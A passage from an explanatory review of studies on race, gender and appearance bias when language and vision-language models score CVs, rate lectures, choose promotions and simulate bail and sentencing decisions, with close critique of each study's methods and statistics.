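In another six results, the only significant path was through qualifications, and in six more it was through name and address. Both indirect paths were significant in 53 results. The researchers warn that their categories are not legal verdicts. For example, education belongs to the "business necessity" path, but an employer could hardly defend marking down a construction labourer for lacking a degree.

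### Direct effects without a stated race or gender

Eighty of the 120 results come from CVs with no photograph and no mention of race or gender. The estimated direct effect was still significant in 49 of those 80 results. Yu and colleagues conclude that models infer these traits from details such as names and education, and that removing explicit demographic information is not enough to prevent discrimination.

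The conclusion is plausible, but the 49 cases are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If a model infers gender from a first name, the effect passes through the name and should count as indirect. Gender can influence these CVs only through the name, state, education and experience, so if the analysis held all of those exactly constant, no direct effect could remain.

To make the estimates more stable, the researchers grouped first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, states into four regions, and education into three levels, so the analysis held these characteristics only approximately constant. Two people in the same name category can still have different names, and any effect of that difference can end up in the "direct" estimate.

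A second problem is that few men have women's names. The direct effect depends on what men would score if they had women's names, so the estimate relies heavily on a few unusual cases. This probably distorted the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores of accountants' text CVs, where the direct effect favoured men by 5.3 points and names and addresses favoured women by 6.2. It is hard to believe that a model adds five points for being a man and subtracts six for having a man's name. The total effect, about one point in men's favour, is much more trustworthy than this split.

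### Adding a portrait to the same CV

Race and gender can affect the score through a portrait, not only through the name, address or qualifications, so a direct effect makes sense here. Yu and colleagues compared 20 pairs of results with and without the picture, and report that the direct effect became noticeably larger in magnitude in 8 of them. For gender, the estimated direct effect shrank in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and occupation.

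Since both versions contain the same CVs, the change in the total effect is a simpler measure of what the portrait did. GPT-4o's results show how it varies:

| Occupation | Men's advantage, no portrait | Men's advantage, portrait | White applicants' advantage, no portrait | White applicants' advantage, portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.31 | −0.30 |
| Construction labourers | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.39 |
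| Schoolteachers | −0.73 | −1.16 | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| Nurses | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.07 | −0.52 |
| Software developers | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.63 |

A negative number means that women, or non-White applicants, scored higher. With the portrait, the gender gap shifted in favour of men in construction and women in teaching, consistent with stereotypes. The race gap shifted in favour of non-White applicants in every occupation.

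Across all four models, portraits shifted the race gap towards non-White applicants in 17 of 20 combinations and the gender gap towards men in 15. This is a reason to doubt that a photograph simply adds to a group's existing disadvantage.

Nearly all the shifts were smaller than 0.7 points out of 100. The main exception was InternVL2-8B's scoring of construction labourers, where men's advantage rose from 0.07 to 7.16 points. Qwen2.5-VL scored the same CVs and portraits and favoured women by about a point. An employer using InternVL could have a serious problem that the average over models would hide.

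Even the small shifts could affect who gets an interview if many applicants have scores near the cut-off. But the published results are differences in average scores, which do not show how many applicants would fall below the cut-off.

The portraits may also explain part of the result. The researchers used CLIP to check that each showed the intended race and gender, but they acknowledge that hairstyles and glasses could vary. A second program's age estimates from the faces differed from the requested ages by 6.6 years on average. If the image generator made one group look younger or more attractive, the models could be responding to that. As in the REFLECT salary task, the effect of a face depended on the job and the model, so results for accountants are weak evidence about nurses.

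### Hobbies, offices and the halo effect

Employers also look at applicants' social media pictures, which, unlike the PopResume portraits, don't all have a plain background. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Blinded by Context* whether irrelevant information in the background produces a halo effect, as beauty filters did.

They had GPT-4o write CVs of medium and low quality for three jobs at a fictional technology company: interface designer, backend developer and regulatory specialist. The CVs contained no names. Models answered ten rating questions about each applicant and explained their ratings. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with one of three kinds of extra material:

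- 200 texts about hobbies, ten for each of 20 hobbies.
- 3,000 synthetic pictures in 25 settings, such as an office, a park or a kitchen. They showed Black, white and Asian men and women, all designed to be good-looking.
- 120 five-second video clips that imitate a remote interview.

A higher rating alone did not count as a halo effect. Kim and colleagues also wanted evidence that the model had relied on irrelevant information, so they measured how far its explanation strayed from the CV. They split the explanation into $N$ clauses, turned each clause and each part of the CV into a vector, and calculated

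$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\max_j \cos(e_i,r_j)\right)^2,$$

where $e_i$ is a clause and $r_j$ a part of the CV. A clause that closely matches something in the CV adds almost nothing to this irrelevance score, and a remark about the applicant's confident smile adds more.

They then divided the total change in the rating into a part that goes along with irrelevance and a remainder:

$$T=a\times b+c.$$

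Here $a$ is how much the extra material raises the irrelevance score, $b$ is how much the rating changes with irrelevance, and $c$ is what remains of the total change $T$ after subtracting the indirect part, $a\times b$. The test requires $T$ and $a\times b$ to be statistically significant and $c$ not to be.

If a picture raises an applicant's total rating by 2 points, and 1.8 of those points are associated with irrelevance, the remaining 0.2 is too small to distinguish from zero, so the picture passes the test for a halo effect. If another picture raises the rating by 5 points, again with 1.8 associated with irrelevance, the remaining 3.2 may be significant. In that case the second picture fails the test, even though it helped the applicant far more.

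LLaVA-OneVision-7B passed the test for a halo effect in 23 of the 25 picture settings, with rating increases of 0.9 to 2.8 points. The much larger 72B version passed in only 8 settings according to the paper's text, or 11 according to its chart, but pictures raised its ratings by 3.5 to 5.7 points in every setting. Counting halo effects would therefore make the 72B version look safer, even though pictures influenced it more.

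The test also depends on the model explaining its rating accurately. If a picture raised the rating but the model cited only the CV, the irrelevance score would not detect the picture's influence. This could happen often, since the explanations that Balasubramanian and colleagues studied rarely mentioned visual cues.

### The same models with text and with pictures

Kim and colleagues conclude that pictures produce stronger halo effects than text. However, most of the models given the hobby texts were not given pictures, so the comparison partly reflects the choice of models. One of the largest changes in the study came from text, when a paragraph about baking lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by 4.7 points.

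Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini took both tests. GPT-4o passed the halo test for 1 of 20 hobbies described in text (rock climbing) and for 5 of 25 picture settings. All five settings looked professional, such as an office or a whiteboard. Eight hobbies appeared in both forms, which allows a closer comparison of the average changes in rating:

| Extra material | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Text about eight hobbies | +0.2 | +0.1 |
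| Pictures of the same eight hobbies | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Pictures in casual settings | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Pictures of the person working | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Professional portraits | +1.5 | +2.3 |

Pictures of an applicant hiking or reading had about as little effect on GPT-4o as paragraphs about the same hobbies, even though the researchers had asked for paragraphs that presented the applicant as disciplined and highly capable. Pictures showing offices and suits had a larger effect, but no text described these. GPT-4o-mini responded more to the pictures of hobbies than to the paragraphs, so only one of the two models provides evidence that a picture has more influence than words with similar content.

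LLaVA-OneVision-72B rated a CV at least 3.5 points higher with a picture than without one, whatever the picture showed, so much of the increase may come simply from including an image. That part of the increase would put applicants without a picture at a disadvantage if others sent one, but would make no difference between applicants if everyone did.

### Settings mattered more than race or gender

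Most of these results concern where the person is pictured, and average over race and gender. Kim and colleagues compared demographic groups in only three small models, and the results differed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B rated men higher than women, by about 0.1 points among Asian applicants and 0.8 among white applicants. White men scored at least 0.4 points more than any other group, and their lead was largest in pictures of indoor hobbies such as cooking and reading. Qwen2-VL-7B gave Black applicants the highest ratings. InternVL2.5-8B favoured men among white and Asian applicants, but slightly favoured women among Black applicants.

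For comparison, the photo's setting alone could change LLaVA-OneVision-7B's rating by almost 2 points. A better photo background might raise a woman's rating by more than the model's gender gap lowers it. Settings can still produce demographic bias if, for example, one group is less likely to have photographs taken in an office, but the study did not measure that.

The videos cannot show demographic bias because every clip featured a white man. The researchers used one type of person to save money and changed only the background. A café background produced a halo effect in five of seven models, though it lowered the rating from one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The clips were also silent, so they left out accent and speech, which a real interview would include.

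*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) asked models to judge professional competence from synthetic videos of people in six jobs, including nurse, doctor and firefighter. The people varied in gender, age and skin tone, and gender influenced open models' answers more than the other two did. The models were not given CVs, so the test is closer to the face-only questions in earlier benchmarks than to screening job applicants.

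When models have to choose a person for a role, they do not always prefer the groups that stereotypes favour. *VIGNETTE* (2025) reports that models selected people described as Asian or Indonesian more often than those described as Caucasian, although other questions in the same benchmark showed the opposite preference. The models showed a more familiar bias on appearance, choosing attractive people more often and fat or disfigured people less often. Together with the PopResume portraits, the results on race suggest that stereotypes in a model's descriptions are a poor guide to which racial group it will select.

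### Ratings of identical lectures

There is very little evidence on promotion. No published experiment seems to have had a vision-language model choose whom to promote from staff files with photographs. The closest experiment concerns appraisal, which often feeds into promotion. It tests whether a teacher's appearance changes the rating of what the teacher says.

In this 2025 experiment, GPT-4o rated lecture excerpts of 35 to 50 words, with 1,000 excerpts for each of four kinds of class: English and mathematics for eight- and nine-year-olds, and English literature and advanced mathematics for graduate students. The researcher placed each excerpt over each of four pictures of a teacher in the same classroom, making 16,000 images. The teacher was a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man, with similar clothes, pose and expression.

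GPT-4o had to rate only the excerpt, from 1 to 10, on clarity, student engagement, organisation and teaching effectiveness. The prompt did not mention the teacher. Any consistent difference in ratings between the four pictures would therefore come from the pictures themselves, which should have had no influence.

Of 32 comparisons by race or gender, 18 were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The largest group of differences was in advanced mathematics, where men and white teachers scored higher on all four criteria:

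| Criterion, advanced mathematics | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.97 | 6.05 | 5.97 | 6.05 |
| Student engagement | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.60 |
| Organisation | 6.91 | 6.99 | 6.91 | 6.99 |
| Teaching effectiveness | 5.81 | 5.86 | 5.78 | 5.89 |

With young children, the gender gap reversed, and women scored higher on clarity and organisation in both subjects and on engagement in English. There were no significant differences in graduate literature. Where scores differed by race, White teachers usually scored higher. But Black teachers scored higher on engagement in mathematics for young children. Their published average for teaching effectiveness there was also higher, although the paper's text gives the reverse.

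Using a single picture for each group is a weakness. GPT-4o had to read the excerpt from the image, and a bright shirt behind the words might make them harder to read. This could produce a gap in scores between two pictures even if race and gender had no effect. Legibility would not explain why the same pictures of women scored higher with young children and lower in advanced mathematics. The gender result is therefore more convincing than the race result, which mostly went one way.

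The gaps are tiny, at most about a tenth of a point, which is equivalent to one excerpt in ten losing a single point. Most managers would not notice this in one review, and it would rarely change the order of two teachers whose lectures differ in quality. But if an employer averaged hundreds of such ratings, random variation would largely disappear and the bias would remain. The bias could then decide between nearly tied candidates, and near ties are common in promotion. The researcher says small biases might accumulate but did not test a ranking or a promotion decision.

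### Choosing whom to promote

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 language models choose between two people in 24 scenarios, using only written documents. In one scenario, the models read two managers' evaluations and decided which employee to promote. In others, they filled a board seat or picked someone to lay off. Because the two documents differed in content, each pair appeared twice, with the male and female labels swapped the second time.

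Across the twelve scenarios where being chosen benefits the person, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in ten of them, including promotions and board seats, but not in two medical scenarios. Rozado calls the effect small. However, men were selected at 0.77 times the rate of women (43.6% versus 56.4%), just below the four-fifths threshold.

Removing the explicit gender label but keeping the names reduced women's share to 54.1%. Differences by ethnicity were extremely small, and for layoffs there was no significant gender difference. Models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time, so the order of the documents mattered as much as gender did. A manager could reduce this order effect by running each comparison in both orders, but that would not reduce the gender gap.

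Like the forced choices between faces, side-by-side comparisons may exaggerate how differently the models rate men and women. Rozado cites earlier work in which language models came closer to parity when they assessed CVs one at a time. But promotion panels often compare a few people directly, so the format is realistic for promotions.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, found a similar leaning when they asked ten models, in twelve languages, to agree or disagree with statements comparing male and female managers. All ten favoured women. Across the study's six workplace topics, models tended to reject the claim they disagreed with more strongly than they endorsed its opposite. Part of the apparent preference for women may therefore be a strong rejection of statements that men make better managers, and rejecting such a statement does not show that a model would promote a particular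 woman.

Managers may also make the decision themselves but use a model to write the appraisal, in which case its wording matters. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) found gender bias in reference letters written by language models, including in details the models had made up. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which examines GPT-4's written evaluations of university teachers, notes that model-written reference letters were less likely to emphasise leadership when the candidate was a woman. A promotion panel looking for leaders could pass her over without knowing that a model wrote the letter.

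The evidence on seniority from tests with pictures is indirect. In the experiments by Gulati and colleagues, Qwen2's average score for "dentist" over "dental hygienist" was 0.63 for men's faces and 0.49 for women's. For "financial advisor" over "teller", it was 0.42 for men's faces and 0.36 for women's. The jobs in each pair share a workplace but differ in pay and authority. However, the model was guessing strangers' jobs without any record of their work.

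*Edu-MMBias* (2026) comes closer to simulating a selection for advancement. A model receives pictures of two students with equivalent written qualifications and either recommends one, for instance to represent the university at an innovation summit, or refuses. However, the prompt includes a sample answer that picks a student because the image "subtly conveys more proactive engagement". A model may therefore judge by appearance because it is following the example, so the results cannot show how it would respond to a neutral request.

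*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* used face-analysis software, not a vision-language model, to estimate the personality traits of 96,000 business school graduates from their photographs. The estimates predicted pay and career advancement. An earlier paper on the same measure, *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, suggests that firms could widely adopt it in hiring and promotion. But a score can predict promotion without measuring merit. If managers already favour people with certain faces, the software will learn to predict that preference, and a firm that promotes by the score will repeat it.

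A proper test of promotion would give models several years of appraisals, change only the employee's photograph, and record whom they promote. It could also include video, since a discrimination complaint against the software company Intuit concerns an automated video interview for a promotion.

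## Simulated bail and sentencing

Several studies of American courts suggest that a defendant's face sometimes affects the sentence, though it should not. A vision-language model trained on past sentencing decisions and photographs of the defendants could learn the same pattern, which is a good reason to test these models.

### Faces and sentences in human courts

In Blair, Judd and Chapleau's (2004) study of felony sentences, defendants with the most stereotypically Black features served up to eight months longer than those with the least, after controlling for criminal history (summarised in *Looking Deathworthy*, Eberhardt, Davies and colleagues, 2006).

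Eberhardt and colleagues studied death penalty cases in Philadelphia between 1979 and 1999. They showed 51 Stanford students photographs of 44 Black men convicted of murdering white victims, without revealing who the men were, and had the students rate how stereotypically Black each face looked. Of the men in the upper half of the ratings, 57.5% had received a death sentence, compared with 24.4% in the lower half. These figures are adjusted for six other factors, including the severity of the murder and the man's attractiveness.

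With about 22 men in each half, the difference amounts to roughly seven death sentences, and it was barely statistically significant. Among 118 Black men convicted of murdering Black victims, the rates were nearly equal (45% and 46.6%). Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that jurors think more about race when the killer and the victim are of different races. If so, the effect of a defendant's face depends on other facts in the case file, such as the victim's race.

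In *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, Wilson and Rule (2015) studied 742 convicted murderers in Florida. Half were on death row and the other half, matched by age and race, were serving life sentences. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate*, 208 online raters scored the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 8, without knowing the men were prisoners. The less trustworthy a man looked, the more likely he was to be on death row. The same link appeared among 37 men whom courts later exonerated, so it can't be explained simply by worse criminals looking less trustworthy.

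This result is disputed. Stephen Macknik points out in Scientific American's *Convicts with Untrustworthy, Aggressive Faces more Likely to Get Death Penalty* that the photographs were taken after sentencing, so time on death row could have changed how the men looked. Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, found little support for the result in three replication attempts, which used the original photographs, several photographs of each person, and a larger sample. Hong, Chua and Freeman's later *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments* found the link again among untrained raters who judged white men's faces. That research covered 400 inmates, according to Columbia University's *Jurors Recommend Death Penalty Based on Looks*.

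Kramer and Gardner also found that the choice of photograph clearly influenced how people judged a face. In tests of models, the output for one mugshot may likewise depend on that picture rather than on the person.

### A bail audit with borrowed mugshots

A bail decision determines whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) had four open vision-language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, make this decision.

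The researchers had no dataset that combined case files with photographs of the accused, so they made one from two unrelated sources. The case files were Hindi bail decisions, machine-translated into English. The photographs were mugshots of Black and white men and women from the Illinois Department of Corrections. To avoid giving away the outcome, the researchers deleted sentences containing words such as "granted", "rejected" and "oppose". They kept 3,316 cases for testing and describe pairing each one with every photograph. The models answered "yes" or "no", and an answer counted as correct if it matched the Indian judge's decision.

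| Model | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio: white men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Idefics3 | 46.8% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48.1% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.1% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The published rates imply that the judges granted bail in about 63% of the test cases, so a program that always granted bail would have been more accurate than all four models.

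Accuracy treats wrongful denials and wrongful releases alike. Basu and colleagues consider a wrongful denial the worse mistake, so they also report the negative likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR}^-=\frac{P(\text{model denies}\mid\text{judge granted})}{P(\text{model denies}\mid\text{judge denied})}.$$

A value of 0 would mean that the model never denied bail to anyone whom a judge had released. At 1, the model denies bail equally often whatever the judge decided. The ratio shows how much a denial should change one's estimate of what the judge did:

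$$\frac{P(\text{judge granted}\mid\text{model denies})}{P(\text{judge denied}\mid\text{model denies})}=\text{LR}^-\times\frac{P(\text{judge granted})}{P(\text{judge denied})}.$$

Multiplying by a number close to 1 changes almost nothing. Working back from the published rates, Qwen2.5-VL's answers on 1,000 typical cases would look roughly like this:

| | Judge granted bail | Judge denied bail | Total |
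|---|---|---|---|
| Model grants bail | 94 | 44 | 138 |
| Model denies bail | 536 | 326 | 862 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

The model denied bail to 85% of the people judges released and 88% of those they kept in jail. Judges denied bail in 37% of all cases and in 38% (326 of 862) of the cases where the model denied it, so a court would learn almost nothing from the model's denial. InternVL3.5's denials were more informative, but they matched the judge's decision only 44% to 46% of the time.

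Basu and colleagues infer from the high ratios that the models deny bail to a large majority of deserving people. The ratios alone cannot show this, because a model that denied bail to 5% of everyone would also have a ratio of 1. Combined with the accuracy figures, they do show it for three of the models, but InternVL3.5 seems to have denied bail to fewer than half of the people whom judges released.

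On average, the models reported high confidence in about 68% of their wrongful denials, which is alarming if a court treats confidence as a sign of reliability. The paper gives no such figure for correct denials, so this doesn't show that the models were especially confident when they were wrong. If they were equally confident in correct denials, their stated confidence would be useless for spotting mistakes.

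### Why the bail audit could miss racial bias

Basu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the four race and gender groups, though they don't show the test. Their audit is therefore much better evidence that these models are unreliable than that they are racially biased.

It is also weak evidence that the models are unbiased. Suppose a model denied bail to 40% of white defendants whom judges had released and 50% of those whom judges had kept in jail, and to 80% and 100% of the corresponding Black defendants. The model would deny bail to Black defendants twice as often, yet the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 for both groups.

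The audit's other measure by group, the share of the model's denials that match the judge's decision, would not reveal the problem either. Every group has the same case files, so judges granted bail equally often in each, and this share varies between groups only with the likelihood ratio. Readers would need the adverse outcome rate, here the share of each group denied bail, but the paper doesn't report it. Without that rate, the slightly higher ratios for men do not establish the researchers' claim that the models denied men bail slightly more often.

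Pairing every face with every case ensures that, as in the REFLECT salary task, no group gets worse files than another. Differences in the alleged crimes therefore cannot create a racial gap, but differences in the photographs could. The photographs are mugshots of different people, not counterfactual images, so the groups may differ in age, expression or picture quality.

The artificial pairing could also hide an effect. The case files describe, for example, charas (a form of cannabis) found in a truck, or the discovery of beef and tools for slaughtering cows. American stereotypes about race and crime may have little influence on how a model processes such a file, and a model might ignore a face that doesn't seem to fit the case. Some files also reveal the gender of the accused, for example by mentioning "his truck", which contradicts the picture when a woman's mugshot is attached.

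Qwen2.5-VL denied bail in about 86% of cases, so a face that made it harsher could raise that rate by at most about 14 percentage points. This left little room for bias to show, and a model that denied bail in closer to half of cases would be a more sensitive test.

The mugshots may have made the models harsher towards everyone, since a mugshot suggests that the person has been in trouble before. Testing this would require running the same files without pictures. Basu and colleagues set out to study the models with text, images or both, but they report results only for text and images together, so their audit cannot show whether adding a photograph made the decisions worse.

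The low accuracy has other possible causes, including the translation and the deleted sentences, which may have contained arguments the judge considered. But retraining the models and giving them access to similar past cases raised the best accuracy to 76%, so the files must contain useful information that the original models did not use.

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) included the missing control, placeholder images that showed neither race nor gender, when it tested how photographs affected predictions of reoffending by GPT and Llama models. The photographs came from a research collection of faces and matched the real defendants only in demographic traits, so they added no useful information about the individual. Matched photographs generally increased accuracy, but so did the placeholders. The presence of a picture mattered more than its content, much as LLaVA-OneVision-72B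 rated CVs higher with any picture attached. Without the placeholders, this effect would have looked like a response to the face.

### Sentencing from text alone

The available experiments on sentencing use text-only language models. The largest, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The researchers defined 65 labels, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online, with 161 possible values in total. They made a version of every judgment for each value, producing 177,100 case files. They left out some cases where a label could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

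The prompt told the model to act as a judge and return a sentence in a fixed format. For each label, the researchers then estimated

$$\ln(\text{months}+1)=\gamma+\alpha T+\beta_{\text{document}}+\varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the file contains the changed value (for instance, a female defendant) and 0 for the reference value. The term $\beta_{\text{document}}$ absorbs everything that stays the same about the case. A coefficient $\alpha$ of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

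With 96 coefficients tested at the 10% level, about ten should be significant by chance. Hu and colleagues found between 19 and 39 significant results for 14 of the 15 models in the main analysis. The exception, LFM 40B, had 12, but this does not make it the fairest model, because its answers were erratic, which makes a consistent bias harder to detect. Changing one label altered the sentence it gave in 59% of documents, compared with 10% to 20% for most of the others. Models with more inconsistent answers tended to show fewer significant biases.

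The direction of the bias varied between models. Hu and colleagues write that models which respond to the defendant's gender generally treat women more leniently, as human courts do. Their own coefficients show this in three models and the reverse in six:

| Model | Sentence for women, compared with men | Sentence for ethnic minorities, compared with Han Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11% | −12% |
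| Qwen2.5 7B | +11% | −10% |
| Mistral NeMo | +8% | −13% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | +7% | −13% |
| GLM-4 Flash | +6% | −9% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | +4% | −6% |
| GLM-4 | −3% | +2% |
| Phi-4 | −3% | not significant |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −4% | not significant |

The six models that gave women longer sentences also gave ethnic minorities shorter ones. An employer or court could not predict either result from the usual stereotypes, or from testing another model from the same company. On a five-year sentence, an 11% difference is between six and seven months.

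Some results suggest that the models were reacting to an unusual detail in the file rather than acting on prejudice about a group. When the file stated that the judge had no savings, rather than a million yuan, Gemini Flash 1.5 gave sentences about 12% longer and LFM 7B gave sentences about 40% shorter. Real judgments don't mention the judge's savings, and a model may treat anything in the file as relevant. A photograph shows race or gender without stating it, so the size of these effects may not carry over to pictures.

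The models were also poor at sentencing in general. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, or 219% of the real sentence. Only a sentence that is too long can be off by more than 100%, so many must have been far too harsh. As in the bail audit, the errors that affected everyone were larger than the differences between groups. More accurate models had more significant biases, which Hu and colleagues attribute to learning from real judgments. The same pattern could appear if these models' predictions varied less at random, because small biases would then be easier to detect.

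*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. That consistency would spare defendants the risk of being assigned a harsh judge, but a consistent model can still be biased, and every defendant in the affected group would then face that bias.

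*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested models for racial bias without stating anyone's race. The only evidence about each defendant was a short statement written in either African American English or Standardized American English. When asked to convict or acquit the defendant of an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of Standardized American English speakers. In a second test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between life in prison and death. They chose death for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standardized American English speakers.

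These gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points are a better guide to the effect of a photograph than anything in *LLMs on Trial*, because dialect, like a photograph, can signal race without stating it. But the models received no other information, and the rest of a real case file could outweigh dialect. The file may also contain a longer statement by the defendant. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) studied such statements in 432,000 decisions by 20 models acting as jurors. Emotional appeals could backfire, and the political ideology assigned to the simulated juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. A sentencing test that includes a statement would need to keep the statement's wording fixed while changing the defendant's face.

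### The missing sentencing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked a vision-language model to set a sentence from a case file and a photo of the defendant's face. The crime scenes that Fraser and Kiritchenko used and the legal questions in FairLens test what a model infers from a picture, with no case file to consider.

Such an experiment would need counterfactual images, with faces and case files from the same country. It should use several photographs of each person, because Kramer and Gardner's results depended so much on which photograph was used. The case file should not state the defendant's race, and its other details should fit every version of the face.

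A test would have to run each case file with the photograph, with a neutral placeholder image and with no image. Comparing the placeholder with no image would show the effect of attaching a picture, and comparing different faces would show the effect of race or gender. Some runs should repeat exactly the same input, because a model can give a different sentence each time.

The researchers should also vary the victim's race. Eberhardt and colleagues found a difference only when the victim was white, so an experiment that used only Black victims, or averaged over both, could miss a similar pattern in a model. They should vary the type of crime for the same reason, since the direction of the pay gaps in REFLECT differed between occupations.

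As with the photographs in FOCUS, the number of case files matters more than the number of requests. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change in sentence when the face changes, and $\delta$ is the smallest average change worth detecting, the number of independent files needed is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$ at the 5% significance level. If swapping faces typically moved a sentence up or down by 12 months (an invented figure), detecting an average bias of one month would take about 1,130 files.

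Besides the average difference in months, the researchers should report the share of each group who get prison at all, and count refusals separately.

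## Comparisons of text-only input with photographs

To find out whether a picture makes a model more biased, researchers need to compare the model's decisions on the same cases with and without the picture. The bail audit did not make this comparison. Audits of text-only CVs provide the baseline, but their results differ on which groups the models favour.

### Text-only audits of CVs

An early audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three language models that turn a document into a vector. The models ranked CVs by how closely they matched a job description, much as CLIP matches faces with phrases. The CVs were identical except for the names, which signalled race and gender (Brookings, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*). The audit used 39,814 combinations of a job description and a set of 80 equally qualified candidates (*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness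 Evaluation*, 2026).

As Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) summarise in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, White-associated names did better in 85% of comparisons, and Black men were the most disadvantaged. The 85% figure does not measure the size of the advantage.

An and colleagues (2025) had models score CVs from 0 to 100. The study used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Women scored higher than men, while Black men scored lower than white men. In the preprint, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Black women scored about 0.38 points higher than white men. Women scored higher than men both in jobs that employ many women and in jobs that employ few.

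*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles and decided whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. A similar test compared men's and women's names. The table shows six of the models.

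| Model | Release | Applicants advanced (race test) | White minus Black | Men minus women | Pairs where the two names got different answers (race test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | +1.92 points | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
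| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | 7.4% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and men. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and none of the 12 tested for gender significantly favoured men. Most leaned slightly the other way. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across model generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model they tested, so their evidence for the earlier bias comes from one model. They also report a single race gap for men and women combined, so opposite effects could cancel out if a model scored Black men lower and Black women higher, as An and colleagues found.

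Small gaps in percentage points can still matter. Claude 3 Haiku advanced only a quarter of applicants, so its gap of 5.8 points implies selection rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women. The men's rate is about 0.79 times the women's, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Names can change individual answers even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two names in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The changes went about equally in both directions, so they cancelled out in the average. Some may reflect instability rather than race, since the audit did not compare two names from the same group.

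### Pay estimates and the wording around a name

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models what an applicant should earn. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title (such as Mr or Mrs), pronouns, group affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. For example, one applicant was described as a "technical lead" as a man and a "people manager" as a woman.

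Five models estimated a salary for every version, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The gap was between $756 and $2,715 a year. Differences by race were less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

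GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men in the first audit but estimated higher pay for men in the second. A follow-up experiment on 300 CVs helps to explain the difference. Keita and colleagues paired the name, title and pronouns of one gender with the descriptive phrases of the other, and measured how much each set of cues raised the salary estimate.

| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns: recruiter | Male-coded phrases: recruiter | Man's name, title and pronouns: senior expert | Male-coded phrases: senior expert |
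|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% |

("n.s." means not statistically significant.)

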